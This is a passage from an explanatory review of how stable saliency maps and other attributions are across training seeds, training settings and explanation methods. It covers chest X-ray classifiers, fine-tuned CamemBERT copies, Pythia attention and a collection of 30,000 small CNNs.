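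XRAI was the most repeatable method, but part of its repeatability may come from the X-ray itself. XRAI derives its regions from the image, so two maps of the same X-ray share many boundaries even if the networks have nothing in common. When Arun and colleagues randomised all the network's weights, the XRAI map was still too similar to the original.

The comparison with the U-Net is also somewhat unfair to saliency maps. A pneumothorax typically covers a small part of the image, so most of a good U-Net's output is blank, and two mostly blank pictures have a high structural similarity. The U-Net is also trained with a target for every pixel, while a classifier's training doesn't specify what its saliency map should look like. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two models need not have the same explanation, but they consider some robustness desirable.

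In the localisation tests, only XRAI did significantly better than a fixed picture made by averaging the marked regions in the training and validation data, without using the patient's X-ray. For SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients, maps from a randomised network located pneumonia better than maps from the trained one.

A faithful map can still locate the disease badly. If a network detects pneumothorax from the chest drain used to treat it, a faithful map should highlight the drain. Poor localisation is a reason for radiologists not to use the map to find the abnormality, and Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation network for that purpose. They can't tell from poor localisation whether the map or the classifier is at fault.

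Some later medical studies have adopted similar checks. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* (2026) compares the share of attribution that falls inside a lesion with the share of the image that the lesion occupies, which is the result expected from an uninformative map. Across 47 patients, the share of attribution inside the lesion tended to be higher when the network outlined the lesion more accurately (rank correlation 0.405). The review *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* advises researchers to measure repeatability across runs and test whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions.

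### Rankings of regions over a whole dataset

Someone who audits a network for shortcuts may not need a stable map for each patient. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes OSCAR, a method that combines the maps of a whole test set. OSCAR divides every image into the same blocks, ranks the blocks by their mean attribution, and takes each block's median rank over all images. This produces one ranking, or profile, per model.

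OSCAR compares the profiles of three models. The first is the model under audit, for example one that diagnoses pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The second predicts the patient's sex, and the third makes the same diagnosis as the first but learned from data in which effusion was equally common in both sexes. A linear regression removes from the first two profiles whatever the third can explain, and OSCAR correlates the remainders:

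```
e_audited = R_audited − fit(R_audited from R_balanced)
e_sex     = R_sex − fit(R_sex from R_balanced)
ρ = corr(e_audited, e_sex)
```

A high ρ suggests that the audited model relies on the regions that reveal a patient's sex. Achara and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays from CheXpert, using 10,000 training images chosen so that almost all patients with effusion were women and almost all without it were men. With Grad-CAM maps, ρ was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for InceptionV3, depending on how they divided the images. ρ fell towards zero as they added images that broke the association. They ran similar experiments on CelebA face photographs, with hair colour and gender, and on ADNI brain scans, with Alzheimer's disease and sex.

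Achara and colleagues tested stability by training each face model with 100 different seeds. The correlations varied little, even though they accept that pixel-level maps are sensitive to randomness in training. The correlations for chest X-rays come from a single seed, so they don't yet show that the audit would give the same result for a retrained X-ray network. For some architectures, stability also depended on the attribution method. Correlations were more stable with LRP for VGG16 and with Grad-CAM for MobileNetV3.

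These results are compatible with those of Watson and colleagues. A small shift in every pixel can make two models' maps easy to tell apart without changing the order of the blocks. Grad-CAM's maps are also coarse, and taking the median over 1,000 test images removes much of the variation specific to individual maps. The median can also hide real disagreement. For example, the imaginary models that highlight opposite lungs for every patient would have the same profile, because each model highlights each lung equally often.

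Some evidence suggests that the OSCAR regions affect the network's decisions. Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of the regions associated with gender inside a ResNet50 trained on the faces. Accuracy for the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender rose from 20.8 to 74.8 per cent, while randomly rearranging the weights left it at about 21 per cent. On the chest X-rays, the same procedure raised the worst group's accuracy from 25.9 to 30.3 per cent for ResNet50 but lowered it from 34.6 to 33.4 per cent for InceptionV3. Achara and colleagues suggest that effusions appear in different places in different patients, so a fixed set of regions fits them poorly. The method also requires aligned images and can miss a shortcut that a network uses for only some patients.

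## Text classifiers fine-tuned two hundred times

The chest X-ray maps may differ partly because the networks diagnosed some patients differently. A group at UCLouvain in Belgium avoided this problem in experiments with text classifiers, whose saliency maps score words instead of pixels. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a language model, changing only the random seed, and compared the copies' maps only for texts that every copy put in the same class.

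### News or opinion

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues fine-tuned 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters, to tell news articles from opinion pieces (*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, 2024). They used 10,000 articles from the website of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, half from each genre, and trained on 8,000 of them. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment leaves out any variability that would come from repeating the pretraining. The random seed determined only the initial weights of the small classification head, the order of the training articles and which units dropout switched off.

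On 1,000 test articles, the copies' accuracy ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 per cent. Bogaert and colleagues wanted a set of copies whose accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another. They compared the highest accuracy in a set, a, with the lowest, b:

```
z = |a − b| / √( p·(1 − p) / n ),   where p = (a + b)/2 and n is the number of test articles
```

Bogaert and colleagues called the copies in the set equivalent if z was below 1.96. The 100 copies with the closest accuracies scored between 95.0 and 95.7 per cent, which gives z = 1.05. With 10,000 test articles, the same gap would give z = 3.3, so whether copies count as equivalent depends on the size of the test set. Bogaert and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that one can always train more copies until enough fall within a narrower range.

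They explained the predictions with a version of LRP for transformers such as CamemBERT. For two news texts of about 50 tokens each, they split the copies' explanations into two halves, paired them up and computed the Pearson correlation between the paired word scores. The correlation would be 1 for identical explanations and 0 for random ones.

| Copies compared | Accuracy (%) | Correlation, text 1 | Correlation, text 2 |
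|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 93.1–96.6 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 100 closest in accuracy | 95.0–95.7 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 100 most accurate | 95.4–96.6 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 50 most accurate | 95.7–96.6 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The correlations were low even among copies with almost the same accuracy, and they depended much more on the text than on the choice of copies. Two texts are too few to show what is typical.

The differences can be large enough to change a reader's interpretation. Three copies with different seeds all correctly classified an article about a parliamentary motion as news. The maps from two of them highlighted punctuation, conjunctions, quotation marks and the first words of clauses, while the third map highlighted the political actors, such as "government" and "European Union".

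The copies could produce different maps even if they compute the same function, because LRP may not be implementation invariant. Bogaert and colleagues also suggest that scoring each word separately may be too simple to explain a model that uses relations between words, and that this mismatch could add to the variability.

The comparison model was a logistic regression trained on 19 features of the text, such as the proportion of adjectives and the use of the first person. Its training has a unique solution, so its explanations are the same every time, but its accuracy was only 88.9 per cent. Its word maps are not completely faithful either, because two of its features, vocabulary diversity and average word length, describe the whole article and cannot be shown on a map of single words.

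Bogaert and colleagues then used CamemBERT's explanations to improve the simple model. They looked for words with high average scores in at least five of ten copies, and found patterns such as verbs of quotation in news and discourse markers like "in short" in opinion pieces. Adding nine features based on these patterns raised the simple model's accuracy on articles from another newspaper, *Le Soir*, from 76.8 to 80.6 per cent. The gain suggests explanations pooled over many articles and several copies can reveal something about the genres, even when single maps disagree. But the researchers chose the features by reading the word lists and may have drawn on their own knowledge of journalism, so the gain isn't a clean test of the explanations.

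They conclude that explaining one copy is not enough. They argue that a court using such a model could offer a defendant many different explanations of the same judgment, and that choosing one would be partly arbitrary. But the court, like the bank with its loan model, has to explain only the copy it used. The other copies become relevant if the defendant asks why the court used this one, or if a linguist wants to know what distinguishes opinion from news.

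### Correlation with the mean explanation

The group first measured variability with a signal-to-noise ratio, which Bogaert and Standaert (2024), in *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*, defined for word scores. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, recommend a correlation instead. If a_s is the list of word scores from copy s, and there are m copies, then

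```
mean of the others:  ā_(−s) = (1/(m − 1)) · Σ_(r≠s) a_r
stability:           (1/m) · Σ_s corr( a_s , ā_(−s) )
```

This is the leave-one-out version, which the group used in its later experiments. It leaves out the copy being compared so that the copy isn't correlated with itself.

A small example shows why they changed the measure. Suppose two copies give three words the scores (2, 3, 4) and (0, 1, 2). Both rank the words in the same order, and both have a correlation of 1 with their mean, (1, 2, 3). Swapping the two scores for the middle word gives (2, 1, 4) and (0, 3, 2). The mean and variance of each word's scores are unchanged, so the signal-to-noise ratio is too. But the copies now rank different words highest, and each list's correlation with the mean falls to 0.65.

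The correlation has a different limitation, because it ignores the overall level and scale of the scores. The lists (2, 3, 4) and (0, 1, 2) correlate perfectly although every score differs by 2. Like an averaged map, an average correlation can also hide groups of copies that disagree with each other. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert therefore recommend also plotting the distribution of each word's scores.

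Correlations with a mean are higher than correlations between two single copies, because averaging removes much of the noise. If the copies deviate independently from a common pattern and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then

```
correlation with the mean of the others ≈ ρ / √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/(m − 1) )
```

With 100 or more copies, the new measure is close to √ρ. The correlations of 0.15 and 0.39 for the two news texts would become about 0.4 and 0.6, even though the explanations would be unchanged.

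In the 2025 study, Bogaert and colleagues also trained copies with the pretrained layers frozen, so that only the classification head could change. Explanations varied much less across these copies. When the researchers kept only the seven highest-scoring words in each explanation of a 51-word text, the explanations from 100 frozen copies contained only ten different words in total, while those from the fully fine-tuned copies contained most of the words in the text. Both kinds of copy start with a random head, so most of the variability seems to arise when training changes the pretrained layers.

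Full fine-tuning doesn't always produce this much variability. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes an experiment with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned from five seeds to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With attributions based on attention weights, the ranking of two neighbouring words was unstable for 14.5 per cent of pairs. Simulating retraining by adding random noise to the attention weights made 88 per cent of pairs unstable. However, the noise moved the weights roughly 20 times as far as fine-tuning did, so it is a poor guide to the effect of changing the seed.

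### One name, a missing name and real articles

The variability also depends on what the classifier has to learn. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a model for each of several tasks, using RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT for French. As before, they selected equivalent copies, kept the texts on which those copies all agreed and explained the predictions with LRP.

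The simplest task used 10,000 English sentences of ten words. Sentences in one class contained the name "John", and sentences in the other contained "James" in the same place. Every selected copy classified all the test sentences correctly, and the stability was close to 1. The explanations gave a high score only to the name, which is correct because nothing else separates the classes.

The copies can disagree about individual words even when stability is near 1. Suppose the name has a score of 1 in every copy and the other nine words have random scores around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The copies rank those nine words in unrelated orders, but the expected correlation with the mean is still about 0.99 because the name's score is so much larger than the others.

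Loncour and colleagues also fine-tuned copies on the same sentences with the words shuffled. Stability was slightly lower, and the difference was significant for all but one of the texts they compared. They suspect the models pick up weak relations between words that are irrelevant to the class.

For another task they kept the sentences with "John" but replaced "James" with a random word, so the second class could be recognised only by the absence of "John". The copies still recognised it perfectly, but the stability for that class fell to around 0.7, which corresponds to a correlation of about one half between two single copies.

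LRP cannot highlight a missing word, because it divides the output score among the words that are present. Suppose a model gives the second class a score of 1 whenever "John" is absent. In a ten-word sentence without "John", replacing any word with anything other than "John" leaves the score at 1. No word is therefore more responsible than the rest, but the words' scores still have to add up to 1. An explanation could give each word 0.1 or give the full 1 to a single word, and both would fit the model's behaviour equally well.

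The correlation could have dropped to 0.7 without the individual scores varying more. Correlation ignores scale, so if most scores lie between 0.09 and 0.11, it depends on differences too small for a reader to notice. A method with a baseline could represent the missing word better. If the baseline is the same sentence with "John" restored, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole difference in the model's output to the word that replaced the name. But the user has to know in advance which word to restore.

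Loncour and colleagues then compared two realistic tasks. In one, RoBERTa had to tell astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, and the copies were 99.8 per cent accurate. The other was the earlier task of separating news from opinion, where accuracy was around 96 per cent. Stability differed significantly between the tasks, and by more than in the experiments with shuffled words or a missing name. It also differed between news and opinion articles. Loncour and colleagues attribute the gap between the tasks to vocabulary, because papers in the two sciences use distinctive words, while recognising an opinion piece requires a closer understanding of how the words relate to each other.

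The two tasks also differ in language, pretrained model and text length (an average of 148 tokens for the abstracts and 339 for the articles), so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of vocabulary. The sentences with "John" and "James" are better evidence that the task matters. Their explanations were almost perfectly stable, so changing the seed, the head and the data order is not enough to make explanations vary. When a single word decides the class, every accurate copy has to use it. An opinion piece contains many overlapping clues, so different copies can rely on different ones, as the linear models with two equal features did.

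### Preferences for positions and punctuation

A stability of 0.7 for sentences without a name is still far above zero. Loncour and colleagues noticed that the highest average scores went to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. The copies may therefore agree partly because their explanations give high scores to the same positions, whatever words are there.

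Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, studied such preferences with texts that contain nothing to learn. Each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens, for example full stops and commas, with a random label. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT from ten seeds each and recorded the highest-scoring token in every test text. They scored the tokens with LIME and a version of SHAP. They also used the gradient and the averaged gradient from Integrated Gradients, each with and without multiplication by the input.

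If a saliency method had no positional bias, its top score would fall on each of the 20 positions equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from this pattern with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1. For sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient had a distance of 0.53 in BERT and 0.66 in ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the start of the text. The averaged gradient was less tied to position, with distances of 0.11 in BERT and 0.16 in ModernBERT, but in ModernBERT it tended to favour full stops over commas.

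They also compared the distributions from different seeds. For positions, the average distance between two seeds was 0.26 in BERT and 0.21 in ModernBERT. For token types, it was 0.19 and 0.23 respectively. These distances were larger than random choices of the top token would produce, so the seed affects which positions and types of token tend to rank highest. Like the classifier used on X-ray maps, this comparison can miss disagreement about individual inputs.

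Kamp and colleagues attribute the preferences mainly to the explanation methods, because nothing in the labels makes one position more useful than another. This doesn't quite follow, because a model fitted to random labels may still be more sensitive to the first token than to the tenth, and a gradient that showed this would be accurate. The differences between methods applied to the same model are better evidence that the choice of method matters.

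To test a task that the models could learn, the researchers used groups of three sentences that either all described causes or all did not. They presented each group in all six possible orders, so that a preference for one sentence's content could not be mistaken for a preference for a position. BERT and ModernBERT both reached F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.98. The distance between seeds was only 0.03 to 0.15, partly because there were three sentence positions to compare instead of 20. BERT's explanations slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. In those texts, the explanation methods also highlighted more punctuation and function words such as "the". This resembles the case of the missing "John", because there is no causal word to highlight.

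### Larger generative models

All these experiments used classifiers of modest size. No published study appears to have measured how much the saliency maps of individual predictions vary between large generative models that differ only in their training seed. Bogaert and colleagues listed generative models as an open question in 2025. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports results for several seeds on GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama, but it varies only the attribution method's seed while the language models stay fixed.

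*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) provides the closest measurement, which concerns attention in Pythia, a family of generative models with ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes. Unlike the copies of CamemBERT, these models share no pretrained weights. Maiorca and colleagues averaged the attention each token in a text received from all later positions and all attention heads, weighted by how much each head passed on from that token. They compared each model's ranking of the tokens with the average of the other nine models. The correlation was 0.78 for models with 14 million parameters, 0.95 at 160 million and 0.94 at 410 million.

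They also report a correlation of 0.90 between two single models of the largest size. The conversion formula gives 0.94 for ten models, which agrees with their result. So even between single models, agreement was much higher than between the explanations of fine-tuned CamemBERT copies.

An average over a whole text can be stable while the maps for individual predictions vary, so the two results are not directly comparable. The attention scores also have no sign, so they can't show whether a token raises the probability of a particular next word in one model and lowers it in another.

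Maiorca and colleagues connect their scores to gradients. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a token's average attention had a rank correlation of 0.635 with the overall size of the derivatives of later logits with respect to that token. They also prove that two smooth models have similar profiles of these derivative sizes if their logits nearly agree for small changes to any input token and both models meet two conditions on how predictions depend on earlier tokens. Smoothness rules out cases like the tiny but rapid sine wave. Two models can predict the same next word without their logits agreeing this closely.

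## Training settings varied across 30,000 small networks

The copies of CamemBERT differed only in their random seed, but training a network also involves choosing an optimiser, a learning rate and other settings, often without a strong reason to prefer one option. Karimi and colleagues measured how much these choices change a network's saliency maps and its predictions, and whether the two change together. They conclude that the relationship between maps and predictions is far from ideal, especially in more accurate networks.

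### The collection of networks

Karimi and colleagues used networks that Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) had already trained for *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, which tested whether a network's accuracy can be predicted from its weights alone. The collection has about 30,000 networks for each of four datasets: MNIST, Fashion MNIST, and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (house numbers).

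All the networks have the same architecture. Three convolutional layers with 16 filters each process the image, the network averages each of the last 16 feature maps to a single number, and a final layer turns these numbers into ten logits. Together, the four layers have

```
160 + 2,320 + 2,320 + 170 = 4,970
```

adjustable weights. Unterthiner and colleagues drew eight settings at random for every network:

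| Setting | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Plain gradient descent (SGD), Adam or RMSProp |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 to 0.05 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² |
| Dropout rate | 0 to 0.7 |
| Type of initialisation | Xavier normal, He normal, orthogonal, normal or truncated normal |
| Scale of initialisation | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| Activation function | ReLU or hyperbolic tangent |
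| Share of the training data | 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent |

Each network trained for 86 passes through its data, whether or not it had finished learning. After Unterthiner and colleagues discarded the few runs with numerical errors, between 29,987 and 29,999 networks remained for each dataset. Many had learned almost nothing. On the three datasets with equally common classes, the most frequent accuracy was about 10 per cent, which a network can reach by assigning every image to the same class.

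Every network was trained with a random seed of 42, according to *dnn predict accuracy*, Unterthiner and colleagues' documentation of the collection. Google Research's training script, *train network*, uses this seed for both the initial weights and the order of the images. The collection can therefore be used to compare different kinds of initialisation, but not different random draws of the same kind, which was the source of variation that Woerl and colleagues studied.

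Even the kinds of initialisation differ less than their names suggest. For a layer in which each unit receives n_in inputs and each input feeds n_out units, He and Xavier initialisation use these standard deviations:

```
He:      √( 2 / n_in )
Xavier:  √( 2 / (n_in + n_out) )
```

In the first layer, n_in is 9 and n_out is 144, so the standard deviations are 0.47 and 0.11. The script's library draws both kinds of initial weights from a truncated normal distribution, so the same seed should produce the same pattern of weights at different scales.

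The script applies the separate scale setting only to the normal and truncated normal types. Changing it has no effect on the other three types, which make up about three fifths of the networks, so an average over the whole collection understates how much the scale matters where it is used.

Varying the share of training data changes how much data a network trains on more than which data it trains on. For a tenth of MNIST, the script takes 6,000 images from roughly the first 7,000 in the file, so most images in a smaller training set are also in the larger ones.

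### Treatment effects

Karimi and colleagues use methods from causal inference. In medicine, a drug's effect on a patient is the difference between how the patient fares with the drug and how the same patient would have fared without it. Doctors can observe only one of these outcomes, so they give the drug to a random half of the patients and compare the average outcomes of the two halves.

For a network, the treatment is a training setting, such as the optimiser. If two networks differ only in that one was trained with Adam and the other with SGD, the effect of using Adam instead of SGD on the prediction for an image is the difference between their predictions, and the effect on the saliency map is the difference between their maps for that image.

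The collection almost certainly contains no two networks that differ in only one setting, because Unterthiner and colleagues drew the learning rate, dropout rate and weight penalty at random for each network. Researchers therefore have to estimate a setting's effect from approximate matches or by comparing groups, as in a drug trial. The random draws make group comparisons easier because networks trained with Adam and networks trained with SGD have, on average, the same mix of other settings.

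The settings act largely in combination, so a setting's average effect can hide much of what it does. For instance, a learning rate that works well with one optimiser might prevent a network from learning anything with another. When Unterthiner and colleagues predicted a network's accuracy from its training settings, all the settings together explained 92 to 94 per cent of the variance. The learning rate alone explained at most 3.5 per cent, and other single settings explained about as little.

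### A distance in place of subtraction

Subtracting one blood pressure reading from another gives a single number for the difference. Each prediction here has ten numbers and each MNIST saliency map has 784, so subtracting two predictions or two maps gives a list of differences with no obvious overall size. Adding up the list can hide large differences, because positive and negative ones can cancel.

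Karimi and colleagues instead use a kernel, a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two objects are. It yields a squared distance:

```
d²(a, b) = k(a, a) + k(b, b) − 2·k(a, b)
```

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

```
k(a, b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² / (2σ²) )
```

It equals 1 for identical objects and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width σ.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and a new optimiser changes the probabilities of two classes from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4). It also changes a map of three pixels from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The effects are

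```
prediction:  2 − 2·exp(−0.08/0.5) = 0.30
map:         2 − 2·exp(−0.32/0.5) = 0.95
```

In both cases, the plain differences add up to zero.

Although the two numbers are on the same scale, the map did not necessarily change three times as much as the prediction in any absolute sense. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared distance cannot exceed 2, so very different pairs of maps all get nearly the same value. The width σ determines how different the maps must be before this happens. Correlations therefore suit these numbers better than direct comparisons of size. If the map follows the prediction, setting changes that strongly affect the prediction should also strongly affect the map.

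Karimi and colleagues divided the networks into eight groups by accuracy and repeated the analysis in each. The most accurate group contained the top 1 per cent, or about 300 networks per dataset.

### Influence through the prediction and around it

A correlation between the two effects doesn't reveal how the settings come to influence the map. In the main causal diagram of Karimi and colleagues, they can do so by two routes:

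```
indirect:  settings → prediction → map
direct:    settings → map
```

This is called mediation in causal inference. Measuring the direct influence exactly would require changing a setting while keeping the prediction fixed, which isn't possible with finished networks because a new setting usually changes the prediction too. Karimi and colleagues therefore approximate it by permuting the predictions, which breaks any relationship between a map and its own network's prediction. Comparing the results with and without the permutation gives an estimate of how much influence passed through the prediction.

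The comparison is only approximate because the permutation creates combinations that never occur. For example, it may pair a network that learned nothing with the confident, correct prediction of a much better one. Any estimate therefore depends partly on how the analysis treats these combinations.

Karimi and colleagues include an artificial explanation method called Identity as an ideal reference case. It returns the prediction itself as the explanation, so training settings can affect the explanation only indirectly, through the prediction.

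### Findings by method

For the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation between the effect on the prediction and the effect on the map rose with accuracy to a maximum of about 0.5, then fell in the top 1 per cent of networks. At a correlation of 0.5, the effect on the prediction linearly explains only a quarter of the variance in the effect on the map.

For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the training settings' effect on the map did not come through the prediction. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, but a map can change whenever the weights change and still have little relation to how much the prediction changes.

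Compared with Identity, the maps did worse in better networks. Karimi and colleagues stress this result because those are the networks people are likely to deploy. It is compatible with the rising correlation for gradients, because a correlation ignores the overall size of the effects. The correlation can rise even if the effects on the prediction shrink by half while the effects on the map stay the same size.

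### The missing weights

The map and the prediction are separate calculations from the same weights and input, so a fuller diagram looks like this:

```
settings → weights
weights, input → prediction
weights, input → map
```

Karimi and colleagues leave the weights out of their main diagram, though they include them in a diagram in the appendix. In the main diagram, the "direct" influence of a training setting on the saliency map therefore includes every change in the weights that doesn't affect the prediction for that image. Some of those changes alter what the network has learned, and a faithful map should reflect them.

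In the linear model with two equal features, for instance, one run ended with weights (1.5, 0.5) without a weight penalty and close to (1, 1) with a small one. The penalty has almost no effect on the prediction for any example in the data, so its entire effect on the gradient map would count as direct influence, even though each map correctly describes its model.

The size of the direct influence also depends on how the prediction is defined. If the prediction includes the outputs for all slightly altered versions of the image as well as the image itself, it determines the gradient of those outputs. All of the influence on the gradient map would then pass through the prediction, even though the networks and maps are unchanged.

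This may partly explain why SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient. SmoothGrad's map describes the network over a larger region around the image, and the output for the original image provides less information about that region. A high share of direct influence would then follow from what SmoothGrad is designed to measure.

Direct influence does indicate a fault if a setting changes the map while the network still computes the same function for every input. Gradients and Integrated Gradients cannot fail in this way when they differentiate that function, because they satisfy implementation invariance, but Grad-CAM can. Finding such failures would require comparing the networks on many inputs around each image, as well as on the image itself.

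### Why Identity is a doubtful ideal

Identity meets this study's standard perfectly, but it is useless as an explanation. A rejected loan applicant would learn only that the application failed because the model rejected it. Identity also gives the two linear models above the same explanation, although they weight the features differently. Karimi and colleagues put "ideal" in quotation marks in their abstract, which suggests that they don't think users would want Identity.

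An informative map has to contain something the prediction doesn't, so even a correct map will differ from Identity. The difference can come from an error in the map or from additional information about the network, and we can't tell which from its size.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how a correct map would score. Take a set of linear models f(x) = w·x with many pixels, and suppose that a change of setting adds a vector Δ to the weights. The correct gradient map then changes by ‖Δ‖, and the prediction changes by |Δ·x|. If Δ points in a random direction relative to the image, |Δ·x| is proportional to ‖Δ‖ times the absolute value of a standard normal number. Let c be the standard deviation of ‖Δ‖ across all the changes of setting, divided by its mean. The correlation between the effect on the prediction and the effect on the map is then

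```
r = √(2/π) · c / √( 1 − 2/π + c² )
```

The correlation is 0.51 when c = 0.5 and 0.68 when c = 1, and it stays below 0.80 however large c becomes. A map without any error could therefore produce a correlation of about 0.5, the highest that Karimi and colleagues found.

Real networks are not linear, and training moves the weights mainly in directions that affect the predictions, so the correct figure for these networks could well be higher. The calculation also uses ordinary distances instead of a kernel. Still, it suggests a more useful reference than Identity. One could run the whole analysis on models whose correct maps are known, such as linear ones, and see how far the other maps fall short of the correct ones.

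### Comparing good networks with bad ones

Sorting the networks by accuracy undoes some of the benefit of drawing their settings at random, because accuracy depends on those settings. Suppose the optimiser and the learning rate are each good or bad with equal probability, and a network is accurate if at least one of them is good. Among the accurate networks, all those with the bad optimiser have a good learning rate, but only half of those with the good optimiser do. If the maps depend on the learning rate and not on the optimiser, they will still differ between the two optimisers within this group.

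Unterthiner and colleagues report that networks in the collection trained with SGD did significantly worse on CIFAR-10 than those trained with Adam or RMSProp. The SGD networks in the best-performing groups therefore probably have unusually favourable values of other settings. A comparison of optimisers within those groups would have to adjust for these settings to isolate the optimiser's effect.

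Sorting also changes how much the predictions can vary within a group. In the lowest-accuracy groups, many networks give nearly the same output for every image, so there is little variation in the predictions for the maps to correlate with. This alone could make the correlation rise with accuracy at first.

At the other end, the 300 best networks may agree closely on most images. Suppose the effect on the map equals the effect on the prediction plus unrelated noise, and the correlation between the two effects is 0.5. If the spread of the effects on the prediction then halves while the noise stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.28. The drop in the top 1 per cent could therefore occur even if the maps change with the predictions exactly as they do in other groups.

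The noise in this example may come from training rather than from the saliency method. Changing any setting sends training along a different path, which may change the map much as a new seed did for the networks of Woerl and colleagues. If the small networks vary in a similar way, even an unimportant change in the dropout rate would alter their maps. As networks become more accurate, their predictions for easy images converge on the right class, but their maps need not converge. The gap to Identity would then grow with accuracy because the networks still differ in how they reach the right answers.

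One could test this by training every combination of settings from several seeds and checking whether a new dropout rate changes the maps more than a new seed does. Unterthiner and colleagues deliberately used a single seed. They wanted to predict the accuracy of unfamiliar networks, which would have been too easy if the training and test data contained near-copies of the same network. In an earlier collection of networks by other researchers, they found that the gap between training and test performance varied about a hundred times less among networks that differed only in seed than among all the networks. But networks that perform similarly may still produce different maps.

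### Lost signs and coarse grids

Karimi and colleagues discarded negative attributions before comparing the maps, which can hide the changes they were looking for. Suppose a linear model scores a loan application with the weights (2, −1), and training with a different learning rate changes them to (2, −3). For an applicant with the features (1, 1), the score falls from 1 to −1, and the decision changes from approval to rejection. The gradient map changes from (2, −1) to (2, −3), but with negative attributions set to zero, it is (2, 0) both times. The comparison would show a large effect on the prediction and none on the map.

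In this example, the full gradient map contains the missing information. So part of the weak relationship between predictions and maps may come from how Karimi and colleagues processed the maps, especially for the gradient and Integrated Gradients, whose scores can be positive or negative. For Integrated Gradients, discarding the negative scores also means that the remaining scores no longer satisfy completeness.

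Grad-CAM always discards negative values in its last step, and in these networks that step has a particular consequence. Because the network averages each final feature map before computing the logits, the Grad-CAM weight of feature map k is w_ck/Z, where w_ck connects that feature map to class c and Z is the number of grid positions. Before the final ReLU, the cells of the map add up to

```
Σ_ij Σ_k (w_ck / Z) · A^k_ij = S_c − b_c
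```

where b_c is the constant that the last layer adds for class c. The total score of the unclipped map is therefore the logit itself, apart from this constant. The final ReLU breaks the equality whenever a cell is negative. For example, the cells (3, −1, −1, 1) add up to 2 before the ReLU and to 4 after it.

The Grad-CAM maps are also extremely coarse. If the networks used the script's default settings, each convolutional layer roughly halves the width of the grid. An MNIST image shrinks from 28 by 28 pixels to 13 by 13, then 6 by 6 and finally 2 by 2. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image ends up as a 3 by 3 grid. Grad-CAM is usually applied to the last convolutional layer, which here leaves only four or nine cells to show where the evidence is. Its poor result in this study may not carry over to networks with finer grids, where Woerl and colleagues found it more consistent than the other methods.

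### Small networks and later evidence

Even the most accurate networks in the collection are much too inaccurate to deploy on photographs. The best accuracy on test images was 56 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 78 per cent for SVHN. According to Unterthiner and colleagues, the smallest convolutional networks they knew of with more than 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 had around a million weights, about 200 times as many as the networks in the collection, and used colour images. The finding that the gap grows in better networks therefore rests on a comparison of poor and mediocre networks on CIFAR-10, and may not hold for networks that work well.

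The small networks also can't memorise their training data. Unterthiner and colleagues saw no overfitting, even in networks trained on a tenth of the images. Larger networks can often fit all their training data in many different ways, which gives settings more ways to change the maps without changing the predictions. But Woerl and colleagues found that wider networks had more consistent maps. Karimi and colleagues' results could therefore understate or overstate the problem in larger networks.

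Karimi and colleagues describe their work as a promising first step towards quantifying the relationship between explanations and predictions. No one appears to have published a replication on the same collection of networks or on larger ones. *Position* (2026), a paper whose title calls explainable AI "causality in disguise", cites the study.

*A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) provides the closest later evidence, from an experiment with a deep network that detects attacks in network traffic. Changing the optimiser from RMSProp to Adam left the SHAP explanations with only one top feature in common, a count of bytes at the start of a connection. Strongly correlated features had already been removed from the training data, so the difference is unlikely to come from two near-identical features swapping places.

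The paper concludes that the result discredits feature-based explanations, arguing that settings such as the optimiser should ideally not influence an explanation. That ideal suits a security team that studies attacks in general. But a team that wants to explain its own detector needs the explanation to change if the new optimiser produced a detector that relies on different features. The team could check whether the detectors rely on different features by altering those that SHAP ranked highest under each optimiser and seeing how each detector's output responds.

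## Settings of the explanation method itself

A saliency map can change even when the network stays the same, because most explanation methods have settings of their own. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested how much these settings matter. They kept the networks and images fixed, so the predictions stayed the same and any change in a map came from the explanation method.

The experiments used two ordinary ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a robust version of each. The robust versions were trained on adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to fool the network. All four networks classified the 1,735 test images correctly.

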